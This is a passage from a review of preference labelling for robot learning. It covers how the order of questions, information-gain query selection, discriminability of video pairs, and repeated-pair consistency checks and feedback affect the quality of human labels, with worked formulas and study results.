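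Annotators who get faster have not necessarily settled on good criteria. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Meanwhile, the three annotators gave longer runs of the same label, and confusion between "negative" and "neutral" got worse. People who labelled examples of social influence for *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) also became faster and significantly more confident, but the quality of their observations improved. The time per pair also fell in the FARPLS study, which is consistent with either outcome.

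### How far this applies to robot videos

Psychologists have studied the order of training for much longer than designers of labelling tools have. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) describes two explanations for why people learn to tell similar things apart better when the differences start large and gradually shrink. One is that easy examples show people which feature to attend to. The other is that practice gradually changes how they perceive the differences.

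If a gradual order helps only by directing attention to the relevant feature, FARPLS may hardly need one, because its charts already name features. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a study by Pashler and Mozer in which the advantage of starting easy disappeared once people knew the relevant feature. In their own experiment, however, the advantage remained. They told 22 people that sounds would differ in speed and trained them on two ranges of pitch. In one range the differences in speed started large and shrank, and in the other they were small throughout. Afterwards, the 20 people included in the analysis were better at the hardest distinction in the range that had started easy, although speed was the relevant feature in both. A gradual order might similarly help people to see small differences in a robot's smoothness, even with a chart on the screen.

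Starting with easy examples can also teach people a rule that is too simple. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people learned to classify striped patterns by combining the width and angle of the stripes. Those who began with hard examples did better, possibly because they quickly gave up on rules based on one feature. The paper's own experiment, which trained people to recognise skin cancer from photographs, found no direct evidence that either order was better. Preferences over robot behaviour usually combine several features, so a labeller whose first pairs all include an obvious collision might settle on "avoid collisions" and think less about speed or grip.

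These tasks all had correct answers, and Wisniewski and colleagues told people after each training trial whether they were right. A labeller comparing robot videos has no correct answer to learn. The results therefore apply better to noticing a difference than to deciding how much it matters.

The order can also change people's answers even when they learn nothing from it. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. Showing two videos together probably reduces this effect, because labellers can compare each video with the other. But someone who has just watched three violent collisions may still be more forgiving of a light knock.

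FARPLS gives each labeller a different order, so two people with the same tastes might answer a pair differently because of what they saw before it. The server would record this as disagreement and show the pair to more people. If everyone began with the same ten pairs, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, they would at least share the same early experience. The server could also measure disagreement on those pairs as soon as two people had answered them.

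## Choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer

The FARPLS ranking does not account for how much the robot would learn from an answer. Other systems choose each pair mainly on that basis, an approach called active selection. Active selection matters most when one person is teaching a robot their own preferences and will answer perhaps ten or twenty questions.

### Why the least predictable answer can be useless

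In active selection, the robot keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, usually sets of weights on known features such as speed and distance from the table edge. After each answer, it updates how plausible each candidate is, as Basu and colleagues' simulated car did. It then looks for a pair of behaviours for which the plausible candidates predict different answers.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a robot can end up asking questions people can't answer reliably if it always picks the one whose answer it is least able to predict. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 seems ideal, because a perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the candidate speeds, the most that one comparison can guarantee. But nobody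 can see the difference between those speeds, so the person would have to guess.

They also prove a more surprising result about volume removal, a popular rule that tries to rule out as many candidates as it can. For a pair of videos, its score works out as

$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the chance that the person picks the first video, averaged over the candidates. The score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when $\bar p$ is 50 per cent. If the two videos are identical, every candidate predicts 50 per cent, so the best possible question by this rule is to show the same video twice. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other pair first.

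### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$ and candidate weights $\omega$, it is

$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H(q \mid \omega, Q)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights exactly, averaged over the candidates. This remaining uncertainty is the person's own, and it is large when the two videos have almost the same reward for them.

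Suppose a robot that carries cans has two equally plausible candidates for what a person wants: mainly speed, or mainly keeping the can away from the table edge. In both, the person also dislikes collisions. The reward gap is 0.1 for the first pair below and 3 for the others.

| Pair | Chance of choosing A if the person wants speed | Chance of choosing A if they want distance | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
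|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical runs | 52% | 48% | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| A is fast and near the edge, B is slow and far from it | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A is clean, B knocks over a can | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The robot cannot predict how the person will answer either of the first two questions, and volume removal gives both its maximum score. But an answer to the first would raise one candidate's plausibility from 50 to only 52 per cent, while an answer to the second would raise it to 95 per cent. The robot would need at least 400 answers like the first to gain as much information as it gets from one answer to the second. The third question is as easy for the person as the second, but it gives the robot no information because both candidates predict the same answer.

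The second question is easy only for someone who resembles one of the candidates. A person who cares equally about speed and edge distance would find it as hard as the first. A fuller set of candidates would include such people, but the formula averages over all the candidates, so it can still choose a question that is easy for most of them and hard for the person answering.

### Tests of the criterion

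Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. They drew 100 random sets of true weights, simulated a person's answers for each set, and used both rules to choose from 500,000 random pairs. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than choosing pairs at random. The simulated people answered according to the same formula that the robot assumed, which probably makes both rules look better than they would with real people.

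The simulations also tested an "about equal" button. The researchers assumed that the smallest difference a person could notice was 1 unit of reward. Under this assumption, a person comparing two identical videos presses the button 46 per cent of the time, and a person comparing videos whose rewards differ by 3 presses it 10 per cent of the time. The button reduced wrong answers under both rules. Learning from the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved the results on three of the four tasks and made little difference on the fourth, so tools that discard ties may be losing useful data.

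In the user study, 15 people judged the driving and tossing simulations and 12 judged a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for the real arm. The 15 people who judged the simulations also compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

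The study didn't include randomly chosen questions, which the simulations suggest would have been nearly as easy. The participants also ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistency. The labellers in the first FARPLS study had no such preparation, and many were still forming their criteria as they answered.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The robot subtracts this penalty from the question's information gain and stops when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. They prove that this is the best time to stop, because a question never becomes more informative on average as the robot learns more. The proof assumes that the person's weights stay the same throughout.

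### How different two runs have to be

Information gain uses a formula to estimate the person's uncertainty, but some researchers have measured what people can judge. For *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. Their answers matched the true ranking less often as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. According to the paper, this problem can be particularly severe when the selection rule favours "informative" pairs.

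Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measured this for a simulated four-legged robot. They define a target behaviour $f^*$ and measure how far each trajectory is from it across $n$ features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$d(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_k \lvert f_k(\tau) - f_k^* \rvert$$

The discriminability of a pair is the difference between the two distances, $\lvert d(\tau_i) - d(\tau_j) \rvert$. Suppose the target is a body height of 45 cm with no tilt. One robot stands 12 cm too low and tilts by 8 degrees, while another has the right height but tilts by 10 degrees. After rescaling, the first robot's errors are 0.3 and 0.4 and the second's are 0 and 0.5, so both are 0.5 from the target. Their discriminability is 0, although they visibly stand differently, because the measure reflects how hard it is to say which robot is better rather than how hard it is to see a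 difference.

Five people each judged the same 105 pairs in a random order. A reference video of the target played at the top of the screen, with the two candidates below and buttons for "Left is better", "Right is better" and "Can't decide". The participants had to consider height and tilt but could weigh them as they liked. They took about seven seconds per answer on average.

For pairs of videos with low discriminability, people chose "Can't decide" about 60 per cent of the time. Above a discriminability of 0.4, all five people could always decide. When they chose a video, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level, and always right above 0.3.

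Without the "Can't decide" button, about 60 of every 100 answers to the hardest pairs would have been random guesses. If 80 per cent of the other 40 were correct, only about 62 of the 100 would be correct overall.

The thresholds may not apply to other tasks. There were only five participants, so one unusually sharp-eyed person could shift the thresholds. Participants could also see both features directly and had a reference to copy, whereas labellers judging by their own taste have no reference, and FARPLS has eleven features. Some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable, because the measure weighs height and tilt equally and participants could weigh them differently.

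### Using discriminability to choose questions

DAPPER uses "Can't decide" answers to train a second network, the discriminator, which predicts whether a person could judge a given pair. When DAPPER picks an older policy to compare with a new one, it is more likely to choose one that the discriminator rates as easy to judge against the new policy. The discriminator's score also makes up 60 per cent of the reward that trains each new policy, so the robot learns to behave in ways that people can tell apart from its earlier behaviour.

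The training reward probably does more than the selection formula to make questions easy to answer. In the published formula, the chance of picking an older policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The easiest comparison is therefore only about 0.1 per cent more likely than the hardest. Larger values of $\alpha$ made questions easier to answer but slowed learning, because the robot kept asking the same kind of easy question.

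The main comparisons used a simulated labeller that couldn't decide below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, though it still needed hundreds. When they used a vision-language model as the labeller, DAPPER reduced the share of pairs the model couldn't judge from 47 to 24 per cent and raised its accuracy on the pairs it did judge from 62 to 85 per cent.

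DAPPER's drawback in a live session is the waiting time. It trains a new policy from scratch for every ten questions, which takes 12 to 13 minutes, and the person then needs about 70 seconds to answer. It would suit a labeller who comes back occasionally, or a setup with several robots training at once.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses skipped pairs in a similar way but works with a fixed set of recordings, so nobody has to wait for new behaviour. Its network places two clips far from each other if people could tell them apart, and close together if people skipped the pair. The system then favours pairs at distances where people usually answer, and among those it asks about the pairs for which its reward models' predictions differ most. With a simulated labeller that skipped often, the robot opened a drawer in 79 per cent of attempts, compared with 65 per cent for the best alternative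 method. *CLARIFY* did no better than other methods at inserting a peg.

Pairs can also be too different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it. In the usual version of this model, a wider gap always makes the answer more reliable. In theirs, judgements get noisier as both options move away from the ideal. Suppose the robot's best guess is that someone wants a can carried 20 cm above the table, but they actually want 21 cm. With the noise setting at 0.5, the model predicts:

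| Heights shown | Distances from the ideal | Chance of choosing the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9 cm and 20.1 cm | 1.1 cm and 0.9 cm | 63% |
| 19 cm and 21 cm | 2 cm and 0 cm | 88% |
| 10 cm and 30 cm | 11 cm and 9 cm | 63% |

Their method computes the best pair directly. It centres the pair on the robot's current estimate, separates the two options along the direction in which the robot is most uncertain, and searches for a moderate distance between them. In simulation, a wheeled robot tuned with this method followed its path more accurately than one tuned with random pairs, and at least as accurately as one tuned with the best pairs from a large pool.

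That people struggle with very different options is a plausible assumption of the model. The DAPPER test doesn't contradict it, because with the heights and tilts used, any pair with a discriminability above 0.4 included a robot at the target or one step away from it, so one option was always good.

### Building better pairs

Any selection rule can only choose from the pairs available. Bıyık and colleagues' pairs came from random actions, which seldom produce behaviour anyone would want. Tung and colleagues designed CRED to create its own:

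1. The computer samples many sets of weights from the robot's belief and keeps a varied few.
2. For each set, it computes the trajectory that a person with those weights would like best.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories.
4. It repeats this in altered versions of the scene and keeps the best pair overall.

Some scenes can't reveal a preference. If a delivery robot's shortest route is paved all the way, people who mind it crossing grass and people who don't will choose the same route. Putting grass on part of that route makes their choices differ. CRED searches for such changes to the street surface, the positions of objects on a table or the wind during a simulated moon landing.

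With ten simulated people, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the landing, 0.979 for a tabletop task and 0.906 for delivery. Removing either the imagined preferences or the altered scenes made learning slower or less accurate.

In the study with 25 people, the tabletop task was to carry a cup of coffee without passing over electronics, and the delivery task was to avoid asphalt roads. One alternative method chose the most informative pair from random behaviour in random scenes. The other showed behaviour based on the robot's average estimate of the weights, with some random exploration. These are the median results after six questions per task:

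| Measure | CRED | Random behaviour and scenes | Robot's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparison (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure except tabletop accuracy, where its advantage over random behaviour was not significant. The random-behaviour method also maximised information gain, so that criterion alone doesn't make questions easy to answer. It had performed about as well as CRED in the delivery simulations, but its trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, and real people found them harder to interpret. Simulated people don't have this difficulty because their answers are computed directly from the feature values.

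The participants knew the goals in advance, so the correlations measure how well the robot recovered the experimenters' weights. They also saw each trajectory as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, which shows the whole path at a glance. Comparing two eight-second videos of an arm among six cans would probably be harder, however the questions were chosen. Six questions are too few to show whether easier questions prevent boredom.

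### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also infer what a robot has learned from the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative pair of trajectories might include one that stays high and never stacks the dishes, which would make the person think the robot was still confused about stacking. In a clearer pair, both trajectories would stack the dishes correctly but carry them at different heights.

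One system chooses questions that maximise information gain plus the probability that the person will correctly infer what the robot has learned. To estimate that probability, it assumes that people remember the last few questions and think the robot is uncertain about features that differed between the two options, but not about those that stayed the same. In an online survey, 50 people could tell which features a robot was uncertain about from watching its questions alone (p < 0.001).

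Ten people then taught a real arm three tasks, answering eight questions per method in each. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing than purely informative ones, but their ratings of the final behaviour didn't differ significantly. In a second study, ten new people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot usually needed two to four. With purely informative questions, people never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12, whereas they stopped after about six of the combined questions.

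People gave fewer answers with the less informative questions because they could see when to stop. However, if both trajectories put the dishes on the wrong shelf, the person can see the mistake but can't correct it by choosing either one. An interface using such questions should probably have a "both wrong" button.

Some participants were also unsure how to answer when one trajectory got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on which mattered more to them. Information gain tends to favour questions with these trade-offs.

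Choosing questions by information gain can also hide the robot's progress from the person. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method favours options that the robot scores as equal. Once the robot's estimate is nearly right, such options differ mainly on things the person doesn't care about, and neither has to be good. In the can example, a robot that has learned that a person cares only about edge distance might show two runs with the same mediocre distance and different speeds. The person sees poor behaviour even though the robot has learned what they want.

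Dennler and colleagues sample many behaviours around the current estimate of what the user wants, group similar ones together and show the user the one at the centre of each group. The options get better over the session and remain easy to tell apart. The researchers report that non-experts preferred this method to the alternatives when teaching an arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures.

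### When saving questions conflicts with helping the labeller

At the start of a session, ordering questions by how informative they are to the robot often gives a similar result to ordering them by how easy they are for the labeller to answer. Both orders favour pairs that clearly differ and tend to reach harder pairs later. In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, questions chosen only for informativeness drew more "I don't know" answers as the session went on.

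Informativeness and ease of answering conflict when people are still working out what they want. Information gain is calculated as if every answer were evidence about the same fixed weights. The experimenters made this assumption easier to meet by asking people to rank the features, telling them the goal or showing them a target video. In Habibian and colleagues' second study, ten people taught their own preferences, and one of them changed theirs several times while stacking dishes.

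Suppose the person in the speed-or-distance example picks the fast run. The information gain from asking that question again falls from 0.72 bits to 0.16, and to about 0.01 after a second such answer. If the person then sees a can fall off the edge and decides that distance matters more, the robot's estimates still show almost nothing to gain from asking about it again. The robot moves on to features it is still uncertain about, and the two early answers stay in the data at full weight.

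A question order designed for the labeller would include some questions that show the range of behaviour, even when the answers are expected to teach the robot little. People seem to want to see this range. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants designed four robot signals, either by answering questions or by searching freely through behaviours. In the free search, they tried an average of 73 behaviours on the robot. Some of these were unrelated to the signal they were designing, and participants generally tried them to learn what the robot could do.

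The right balance depends on the length of the session and where the criteria come from. Four questions used to show the range are a third of a 12-question session but about 4 per cent of the 105 that each person answered in the FARPLS study. If every pair in a fixed pool will get several answers, changing the order doesn't reduce the number of questions, so the order can be chosen to suit the labeller. If written instructions already set the criteria, as they did for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, the robot can choose questions by information gain from the start.

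The hardest case is a short session with someone judging by their own taste. Playing a varied set of clips first, without asking for any answers, would show the person the range of behaviour without using up questions. A designer could also use Bıyık and colleagues' cost term to favour pairs that show unfamiliar behaviour. Neither method would reveal that a person has changed their mind about a preference the robot has already learned. Detecting that requires a question whose answer the robot can already predict with confidence, which a rule based only on information gain will almost never select.

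## Checking consistency and giving feedback during the session

Repeating a question teaches the robot little about a preference it has already learned, but it can reveal that a labeller has changed their mind, lost concentration or never had a strong preference. FARPLS therefore shows some pairs twice and tells labellers how consistent their answers were.

### Repeated pairs, messages and a progress bar

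The system shows 15 new pairs, then repeats one of them at random. After every ten more new pairs, it repeats another randomly chosen earlier pair. A session of 105 new pairs therefore includes 10 checks and 115 questions in total.

If a labeller gives the same answer when a pair is repeated, FARPLS shows a pop-up message telling them that they have been "rather careful and thorough". If the answers differ, the message begins "Feeling tired?" and asks the labeller to take a break if necessary and stay attentive. A progress bar at the bottom of the page has ten steps, one for each check. It doesn't show the number of pairs because Lyu and colleagues thought a large number might overwhelm people. In their user study, the plain interface also had the repeated pairs and the progress bar, but not the messages.

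These features address the first 12 labellers' complaints. The bar shows roughly how many pairs are left, the messages give feedback on the quality of the answers, and the suggestions to rest are for people who found the work exhausting. FARPLS does not show whether the robot is improving, because no robot learns during the session. Several people in the later study said that seeing the robot's progress would make the work more rewarding. The questions that Habibian and colleagues designed to reveal a robot's learning come closer to showing this progress.

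The bar moves to its next step just before each repeated pair, so an observant labeller could learn when to expect a check.

### What a consistency score measures

The consistency score is the share of checks on which the labeller repeated their first answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a labeller gives their settled answer with probability $p$, independently each time. The two answers match if both are the settled one or both are the other one, so the chance of a match is

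$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

Someone who guesses has a $p$ of 0.5 and still matches half the time. In the user study, the average score was 0.79 with the plain interface and 0.89 with FARPLS, which correspond to a $p$ of about 0.88 and 0.94.

These are upper estimates, because some pairs are harder than others. A labeller who was certain about 58 per cent of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 0.79, but would give their settled answer 79 per cent of the time on average. The true average could therefore be from 0.79 to 0.88 for the plain interface and from 0.89 to 0.94 for FARPLS.

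FARPLS also accepts ties. If a labeller gives their settled answer with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between the other two options, two answers to the same question match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2/2$. This hardly changes the estimates of $p$, but someone pressing buttons at random would match a third of the time rather than half.

The third button, "no preference", matters more on close pairs. Suppose someone slightly prefers the left video and chooses it 60 per cent of the time when there are two buttons. If they see the pair twice, their answers will match 52 per cent of the time. With three buttons, they might answer "left" 40 per cent of the time, "no preference" 40 per cent and "right" 20 per cent, and their answers would match only 36 per cent of the time. A check that requires identical labels treats a change from "left" to "no preference" the same as a larger change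 from "left" to "right". People also vary widely in how often they use the button. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent among the annotators who compared pairs.

Memory raises the score. A labeller who recognises a pair can repeat their earlier answer without judging the videos again. If they remember a share $m$ of the repeated pairs, the chance of a match becomes

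$$m + (1-m)\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]$$

If people using the plain interface remembered none of the repeated pairs and FARPLS users remembered 48 per cent, the scores of 0.79 and 0.89 would correspond to the same $p$ of 0.88. Such a large difference in memory seems unlikely, but some difference is plausible, because FARPLS users spend longer on each pair and see charts and numbered collisions that may make it easier to remember.

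People are more likely to remember a pair if it repeats soon after they first see it. If the system picks evenly from all earlier pairs, about 2.4 of the 10 checks will repeat one of the ten most recent new pairs. A minimum gap would prevent this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI-written answers were, and at least 12 other items separated each pair from its repeat.

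Picking at random from the earlier pairs also favours the start of the session, because those pairs are eligible for every check. The first 15 pairs make up 14 per cent of the session but would supply about 35 per cent of the checks. In FARPLS, many of these are the distinct pairs that the server shows first, which people may find easy to answer the same way twice. The plain interface uses a random order, so easier checks might explain part of the difference in scores. But labellers give these answers before they have settled on their criteria, which should lower the score.

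Ten checks also give little information about any one person. Someone guessing between two buttons would score 0.8 or more in about one session in 18, and would see the message praising their care an average of five times per session. Someone with a $p$ of 0.94 would see "Feeling tired?" at least once in 69 per cent of sessions.

### Why the same person answers differently

The reminder message is based on the assumption that a mismatch comes from fatigue or inattention, but the two videos may simply be about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful person choosing between two runs with a reward gap of 0.1 will give the same answer twice only about half the time. With a gap of 3, the answers will match 91 per cent of the time.

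Recent work on text supports this, although the evidence is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between pairs of AI-written answers to their own earlier queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). When they had first called one answer "much better", they repeated the choice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers used only the clear preferences to build and test their reward model.

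The 68 per cent is well below either FARPLS group's score. A longer gap between judgements is one likely reason, but the tasks differ so much that the comparison is loose. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert correcting the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin agreed with their own earlier decisions more than 99 per cent of the time, weeks or months later. The expert was applying a fixed scheme to formulaic phrases, and the paper describes its figures as an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to judge consistently.

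People can also change how they interpret something while still noticing the same details. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Similarly, a labeller shown the same robot behaviour twice might notice a can brush the table both times but object to it only once.

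The previous answer can also cause mismatches. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* reports that people judging whether something was tilted left or right tended to repeat the response they had just given. A repeated robot pair usually follows a different question than it did the first time, so when the choice is close, this habit could push the two answers in different directions.

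*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical chatbot exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 they had constructed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant at the time. They attributed only four to misreading or confusion about the task. They inferred these causes from the content and the scores, so the exact split is uncertain, but telling people to rest would not have helped in most cases.

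Dropping the least consistent labellers may also be unwise. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model. With robot videos, it might mostly remove people who care about several criteria and therefore find many pairs nearly equal.

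A designer could instead record a mismatch as a tie. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this with AI judges, which compare each pair in both orders. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping both contradictory answers has the same effect as storing two ties. In the earlier example with returns of 2 and 1, the losses for the two answers (0.31 and 1.31) add up to twice the loss for a tie (0.81). Recording a tie suits close pairs, but it is wrong for someone like P05, who changed his mind about collisions, because his later answer better reflects what he wants.

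### What a perfect score can hide

Someone who never thinks about contact force can still answer a repeated pair consistently, because they ignore force both times. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about people who interpret an instruction differently from everyone else but always in the same way. Repeated pairs therefore could not have revealed how many users of the plain interface overlooked contact force.

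Someone who always clicks "left" would also score 100 per cent if the videos appeared on the same sides both times. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether FARPLS swaps them. Swapping is an easy fix, because that person would then choose a different video each time and score 0. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* swapped the sides in all its repeated pairs.

Swapping also exposes a milder bias. Suppose that on close pairs a labeller clicks "left" 70 per cent of the time whatever the videos show. On a repeat, they will choose the same video 58 per cent of the time if the sides stay the same, and 42 per cent if they swap. A system that used both kinds of repeat could estimate the bias from the difference. Swapped repeats alone wouldn't show whether a low score came from this bias or from weak preferences.

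### Pairs with a known answer

Repeated pairs compare a labeller only with themselves. Designers can also include pairs whose answer they already know. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, recruited about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics to judge clips from simulated robots, games and driving. The researchers answered a small set of questions themselves and discarded crowd labels that didn't reach a set accuracy on them. They also showed workers five worked examples with explanations. In a test on a simulated left turn in traffic, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and together they brought agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. Some of this gain is expected, because removing labels that disagree with experts raises agreement with experts.

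*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) used a much looser standard. After a quiz on what each quality meant, it excluded only workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30 per cent of its hidden test questions.

These checks work when everyone is applying the same instructions. When labellers are supposed to give their own preferences, a check pair needs an answer that almost anyone would choose, such as the same run with and without a can falling off the table. Such pairs are rare. If the eleven FARPLS features were independent and people agreed which direction was better for each, one trajectory would beat the other on all of them in about one pair in 1,024, and the user study had only 435 pairs. A designer would probably have to stage these pairs in simulation, and they would be so easy that they would test little beyond whether the labeller was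 paying attention.

A simpler version shows the same item on both sides, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did twice for each person. With robot videos the right answer would be "no preference", so the interface needs a tie button, and someone who always presses it will pass the check.

### Cycles

A labeller's answers can also contradict each other without any repeated pair. This happens when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose three runs have these values:

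| Run | Time | Nearest approach to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 4 cm |
| B | 5 s | 6 cm |
| C | 6 s | 8 cm |

Suppose someone picks the faster of two runs unless the slower one stays at least 3 cm further from the edge. Runs A and B differ by only 2 cm, so the person chooses A for its speed. They choose B over C for the same reason. But C stays 4 cm further from the edge than A, so they choose C over A.

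A person can prefer run A to run B, B to C, and C to A without making a mistake, and would answer every repeated pair the same way. But no reward model can fit all three answers, because A would need a higher return than B, B a higher return than C, and C a higher return than A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best by giving all three runs the same return.

Careless answers also produce cycles. If someone has a fixed ranking of three runs and gives their settled answer with probability $p$ on each pair, the chance of a cycle is

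$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 25 per cent for someone who guesses and about 10.5 per cent at a $p$ of 0.88. It is half the chance of a mismatch on a repeated pair, which is $2p(1-p)$. If a labeller produces many more cycles than this, they may be following a rule like the one above, or their criteria may have shifted between questions.

FARPLS could look for cycles without asking people any extra questions. If each person's 105 pairs were a random sample of the 435, they would include about 56 sets of three in which the person had judged every pair, compared with ten repeated pairs. However, a cycle doesn't show which of its three answers is the odd one out, and close pairs produce cycles even when people are careful.

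The checks catch different kinds of labeller. In this table, the known-answer pair has one clearly better video, and the sides of the videos are random:

| Labeller | Match on a repeat, same sides | Match on a repeat, swapped sides | Correct on a known pair | Cycles among sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks "left" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Clicks "left" or "right" at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
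| Always clicks "no preference" | 100% | 100% | 0% | None |
| Ignores contact force but is otherwise steady | 100% | 100% | 100%, unless force decides it | None |
| Follows the 3 cm rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | Some |

Only a pair with a known answer that depends on force would catch a labeller who ignores force, and the labeller would need some display of force to answer it. A chart or a keyframe button would help this labeller more than any check.

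Very high consistency can also be suspicious. In Shvets's study, language models placed the labels more consistently from one run to the next than the human expert did. Shvets suggests that if labels presented as human are too stable, they may have come from a model, which is a concern for anyone paying strangers to label videos online.

### Does feedback improve judgement?

The strongest evidence comes from a simple visual task. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) showed 443 people a grid of 49 letters for half a second and asked whether it held more Xs or Os. Each person did this 330 times and rated their confidence after each answer. About half saw "correct" or "wrong" after each rating.

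The researchers separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell the two kinds of grid apart, from bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the grid. Feedback made no difference to sensitivity (1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without). In a second experiment, 60 people did 500 trials a day for a week. Both groups got better with practice, but feedback again didn't improve sensitivity.

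Feedback reduced bias a little. People's tendencies to favour X or O varied less in the group that received it (p = 0.035), although a less powerful test of the same effect fell just short of significance. People who were better at the task also tended to be more confident when they received feedback (a correlation of 0.27), but not when they didn't (0.006). The group that received feedback answered faster too.

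The participants then did a similar task with red and blue circles and no feedback. The group that had received feedback still answered faster but no longer had an advantage in bias or confidence. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy for a particular task but doesn't train their perception.

If the same is true of robot videos, feedback won't help a labeller see a light collision they would otherwise miss. It might correct a habit of favouring the left video, but the FARPLS messages don't contain enough information for that. Unlike "Wrong", which marks a specific answer as a mistake, "Feeling tired?" doesn't identify the pair that prompted it or what the labeller chose the first time, and neither of the two answers need be a mistake. Lyu and colleagues suggest trial-by-trial feedback as one way to correct labellers' overconfidence, but judgements of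 taste have no right answer to report.

Feedback also corrects some habits only partly. In *Feedback reduces but does not eliminate confirmation bias*, Maechler, Donner and Stocker (2024) found that feedback weakened but did not remove people's tendency, after making a choice, to give more weight to later evidence that agrees with it. A labeller who decides three seconds into a video that one robot is better might still discount a collision near the end, even after repeated reminders.

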